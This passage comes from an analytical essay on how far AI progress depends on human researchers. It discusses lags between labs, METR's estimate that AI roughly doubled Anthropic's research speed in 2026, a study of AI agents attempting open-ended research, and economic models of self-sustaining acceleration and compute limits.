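These cases partly test Amodei's assertion that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. The refutation of ETH strongly supports this assertion for a single company at the frontier. If OpenAI had never attempted the problem, Anthropic's model would still have found its algorithm on 16 October. This is better evidence than any list of similar products, because neither company was following the other.

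For companies further back, the usual evidence is how long the first rival takes to match a leader's model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus beat it on most standard tests about a year later. R1 took about four months to match o1. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. The best Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

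But this lag measures how quickly a company can follow a leader, and Amodei's claim is about what would happen without one. Suppose a follower matches the leader after g months, and seeing the leader's product saved it s months of work. Without the leader, the delay would have been g + s months. For R1, g is about 4, so if seeing o1 saved DeepSeek a year of trying other things, the delay would have been about 16 months.

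Nobody has measured s, but there is a hint that it isn't zero. In November 2023, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a model with a new ability to solve mathematical problems, a project widely taken to be a forerunner of o1. Nobody released such a model for the next ten months. Within about four months of o1's release, DeepSeek and Moonshot had both matched much of what it could do. OpenAI's demonstration may have prompted them, or better base models may have made the method workable for everyone at about the same time. We can't tell which from the timing alone.

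Amodei also expects authoritarian states to keep developing AI if the democracies stop. Chinese developers would then lose several things that have kept their lag short, including published research, American products to study and the pressure of a visible race. They would still be short of advanced chips if the export controls held. They would probably continue, since they have skilled researchers and strong reasons to want powerful AI, but following seven months behind does not show that they could lead at the same speed.

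## AI research done by AI: how far progress still depends on people

The companies in these races all employ human researchers, but AI systems now do a growing share of the researchers' work. We can therefore take literally the idea of progress that doesn't depend on people, and ask what would continue if people did less.

The main steps in AI research are choosing a problem, designing experiments, writing the code, running the experiments, judging the results and buying the compute. By late 2026, AI systems wrote much of the code and could run experiments for days with little help. They were far less reliable at designing open-ended studies and at recognising when one had failed. People still set the overall goals and paid for the chips.

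### What AI systems do at each step

Coding is the part of AI research that has changed most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects AI companies' published figures. Engineers at Anthropic each added about eight times as many lines of code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

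None of these figures measures research progress directly. If a researcher spends half of each week coding, and AI makes that half eight times as fast, the same work takes 56% of the time (0.5 + 0.5/8), so output rises 1.8-fold. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Staff estimates are also unreliable. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at judging such effects. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster.

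AI systems have also begun to run whole projects, and some have written papers that passed peer review. In 2025, for example, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. But reviewing at AI conferences is inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same submissions to two committees, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

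In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a stricter test. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, and gave each to an AI agent, a model that works through a long task using tools. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data have changed. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

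The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with hypotheses much like the authors' own but abandoned them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents added caveats rather than starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, that model failed in much the same ways.

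Two projects are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. No human team tried to answer the same questions in six days, so the agents' work was compared with months of expert work. AI companies have also released stronger models since. The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could do the engineering but lacked the judgment, though it doesn't show how long that will last.

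AI systems do better when a computer can score the result. According to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, leading models usually beat people at well-defined optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers on decisions made during AI research. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

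Agents' success at optimisation has limits too. In July 2026, a METR team including Cunningham studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. An agent found its first improvements for less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but it fits the pattern in which agents quickly find the easy improvements and then struggle.

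Compute depends on people more directly. AI companies pay for much of it with outside investment, so they need investors to believe in future profits. They also need places to put the chips, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, and published their conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence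 interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these figures to estimate that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. A speed of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that increase is 0.72, which brings the speed to about 1.7. The table applies this calculation to METR's other analyses.

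| Overall speed compared with the earlier rate | Speed from AI alone, if AI caused 50% of the gain | Speed from AI alone, if AI caused 80% of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (METR's lowest result) | 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 (including other companies' models) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.9 (METR's highest result) | 1.95 | 2.5 |

The estimate surprised Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026). In August, their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had extrapolated how much AI speeds up programmers. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. They now expect that, if nobody deliberately slows development, in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

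Several of the forecasters' methods point to 2027 or 2028. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its assumptions. Extending staff reports of productivity gives mid-2028. Their main model, restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 estimate, gives February 2027. METR's report and Anthropic's data influence most of these methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The forecasters also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, and they could not establish why their earlier model had gone wrong.

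The 1.7 estimate has several weaknesses. The figure of 80% is a guess, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The result was lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models were included. To explain this, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error. Most of the benchmarks also have clear answers, so models may have improved less at work without them.

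Anthropic's statements offer some support for a large effect. In August, it said in a public document that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

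Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration": progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. The company said in its share-offering documents that it might soon meet this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. But these judgments rely on the same company's data, so they do not independently confirm METR's estimate.

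### Whether progress can feed itself

A company that progresses twice as fast with AI's help may simply have a better tool. It matters more whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed.

Their model starts from the equation for producing ideas that economists have applied to computer chips, in which progress becomes harder as knowledge grows. They add a loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

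(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on capability) > 1

The return to research is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because each has roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when a developer uses 2.7 times as much compute. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so raising the index by one point takes an algorithmic improvement of about 1/6.5, or 15%.

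After a one-point improvement in a model, further ideas are harder to find, and keeping up the same pace takes about 15% more research effort. The improved model must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to start a self-sustaining acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had no clear overall effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point multiplied it by 4^(1/16), or about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, and coding is only part of research, so the true gain may be smaller. But they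 note that AI's contribution is growing, and they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but could be soon.

That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. If all of the fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the recent gain per point would be about 19% (4^(1/8) ≈ 1.19), which is above the threshold. The threshold itself changes with the rate of algorithmic progress. The table shows it for other published estimates of that progress, keeping growth in research effort at threefold a year.

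| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest rate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold recently, partly because companies use much more AI in their research, and this would raise the threshold again. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI assistance.

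Their conclusion is compatible with the estimate METR published two months later. Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as before and still be unable to keep accelerating with a fixed staff and a fixed number of chips.

An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient reduces the total compute from 100 units to 50 + 5 = 55, a 1.8-fold gain. However much AI improves that part, the total gain cannot exceed twofold until a person or another system improves the other part. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a "growth spurt".

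### Better algorithms with the same chips

AI could do all the research and still depend on people to supply more chips. How strongly it depends on them is uncertain, because economists can describe the relationship between algorithms and compute in very different ways. The usual formula is

C = A × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with an extreme case:

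C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. In the extreme case, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and T both start at 100, in arbitrary units, and AI researchers then make the algorithms ten times better.

| | A | T | C = A × T | C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Algorithms ten times better | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
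| Compute ten times larger as well | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the usual formula, the new algorithms make AI ten times as capable on the same chips. In the extreme case, they make it no more capable until the company adds compute. This would break the loop, because the AI would be no better at finding the next improvement. The result in the extreme case also depends on the starting point. If A had started at 50, the tenfold improvement would have doubled capability, from 5,000 to 10,000, before compute became the limit.

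The truth probably lies between the usual formula and the extreme case. The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with compute, which the usual formula cannot explain. But transformers were also better in small experiments, which the extreme case rules out when compute is already the limit.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason why past gains have depended on compute. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so their researchers looked for methods that would use them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that suit smaller training runs, as many university laboratories already do. A shortage would then change the direction of research as well as its speed.

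In the extreme case, investors, chipmakers and governments would still control the pace of progress even if AI did every other step. Under the usual formula, AI systems could keep improving for some time in existing data centres.

### Capabilities and their effects

The contingent view now has defenders who accept that AI is advancing fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society. But they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

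They give the example of medicine, where AI might design promising drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and suggest asking whether regulators could approve safe alternatives to some tests. They also reject the idea that existing institutions should stay as they are. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, noting that both had enormous effects but remained within human control.

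This is mostly a claim about how AI changes the world rather than what AI systems can do. A company could automate all its research while hospitals took twenty years to adopt the results. So slow adoption across the economy would be little evidence against the claim that nature fixes what AI can become. It could still slow progress in what AI can do, because companies with fewer customers have less money for chips.

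Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" in AI capabilities between checkable and open-ended tasks. There is good reason to expect such a gap, because training requires a score, and a computer can score a proof or a program much more easily than a judgment about which problem is worth a year's work. For example, AI systems could refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis partly because a computer can check a proof.

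The main experimental support Kapoor and Narayanan cite is the study in which the authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They helped carry out that study, so it and their essay are not independent evidence. A single comparison in mid-2026 also cannot establish that the gap is growing. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would show whether open-ended research is catching up.

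People who expect AI to automate research completely have a strong reply to concerns about bottlenecks, because an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is trained, without persuading hospitals or waiting for clinical trials. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing return that would stop further acceleration. If the remaining gap between AI and human researchers is judgment, more capable models may close it. An AI that could replace the best researchers would by definition be able to handle open-ended work.

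Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest a way to train that judgment. The AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, so their reviews might serve as a score for training better researchers. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Somebody would have to test the AI reviewers on good papers before relying on them.

The reply is more convincing about capabilities than about effects. AI companies can shorten their own procedures, but nobody can observe the ten-year effects of a drug in a month. Even on capabilities, METR's finding covers only the near future and does not rule out a bottleneck appearing once AI does most of the work. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that AI will first accelerate at tasks that computers can check, and that broader abilities will follow more slowly.

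Those who expect rapid automation believe that AI research will soon need fewer people, but that people could still prevent further progress. Mowshowitz writes that governments could stop the companies or that the companies could choose to stop, and Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause or slow down.

### Why progress without people would not prove an attractor

If AI systems eventually do every step of the research and capabilities keep rising, that would refute the claim that progress needs human researchers, but it would not show that progress has an attractor. A frictionless pendulum also keeps moving when nobody pushes it, but its path still depends on how it started.

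Automated researchers would start from choices that people had made. They would learn from human writing, run on chips that people designed and use software built around transformers. They would also inherit goals from people. A system told to raise its score on coding benchmarks would probably get better at coding, but a company with different customers might have given it another goal. If each generation of AI then trained the next to meet similar goals, the original choice could persist long after people had stopped thinking about it.

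A self-sustaining acceleration could make initial differences larger. Suppose that algorithms of quality A improve at a rate proportional to A^p, with staff and compute fixed. Progress accelerates by itself if p is above 1. If one company's algorithms start 10% better than another's and p is 0.5, the lead shrinks to less than 2% by the time the company behind has improved its algorithms 36-fold. If p is 1.5, the lead grows to 92% by then.

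In the slower case, diminishing returns remove differences between the companies. In the accelerating case, a small advantage from a lucky hire or an early investment grows into a large one. This does not refute the claim that nature fixes what the companies find, because both might still be following the same path, with one further along. But neither company's speed is evidence that they are on the same path.

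Researchers could look for an attractor by starting several automated laboratories with different data, chips, network designs and goals, and keeping them from seeing one another's work. If the laboratories converged on similar methods and abilities, human choices at the start would be a much less plausible explanation for the path progress took. If they kept diverging, progress could be independent of human labour and still depend on decisions that people made years earlier. Nobody seems to have run this experiment. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would probably be poorly suited to it, because they settled on an approach early and seldom reconsidered.
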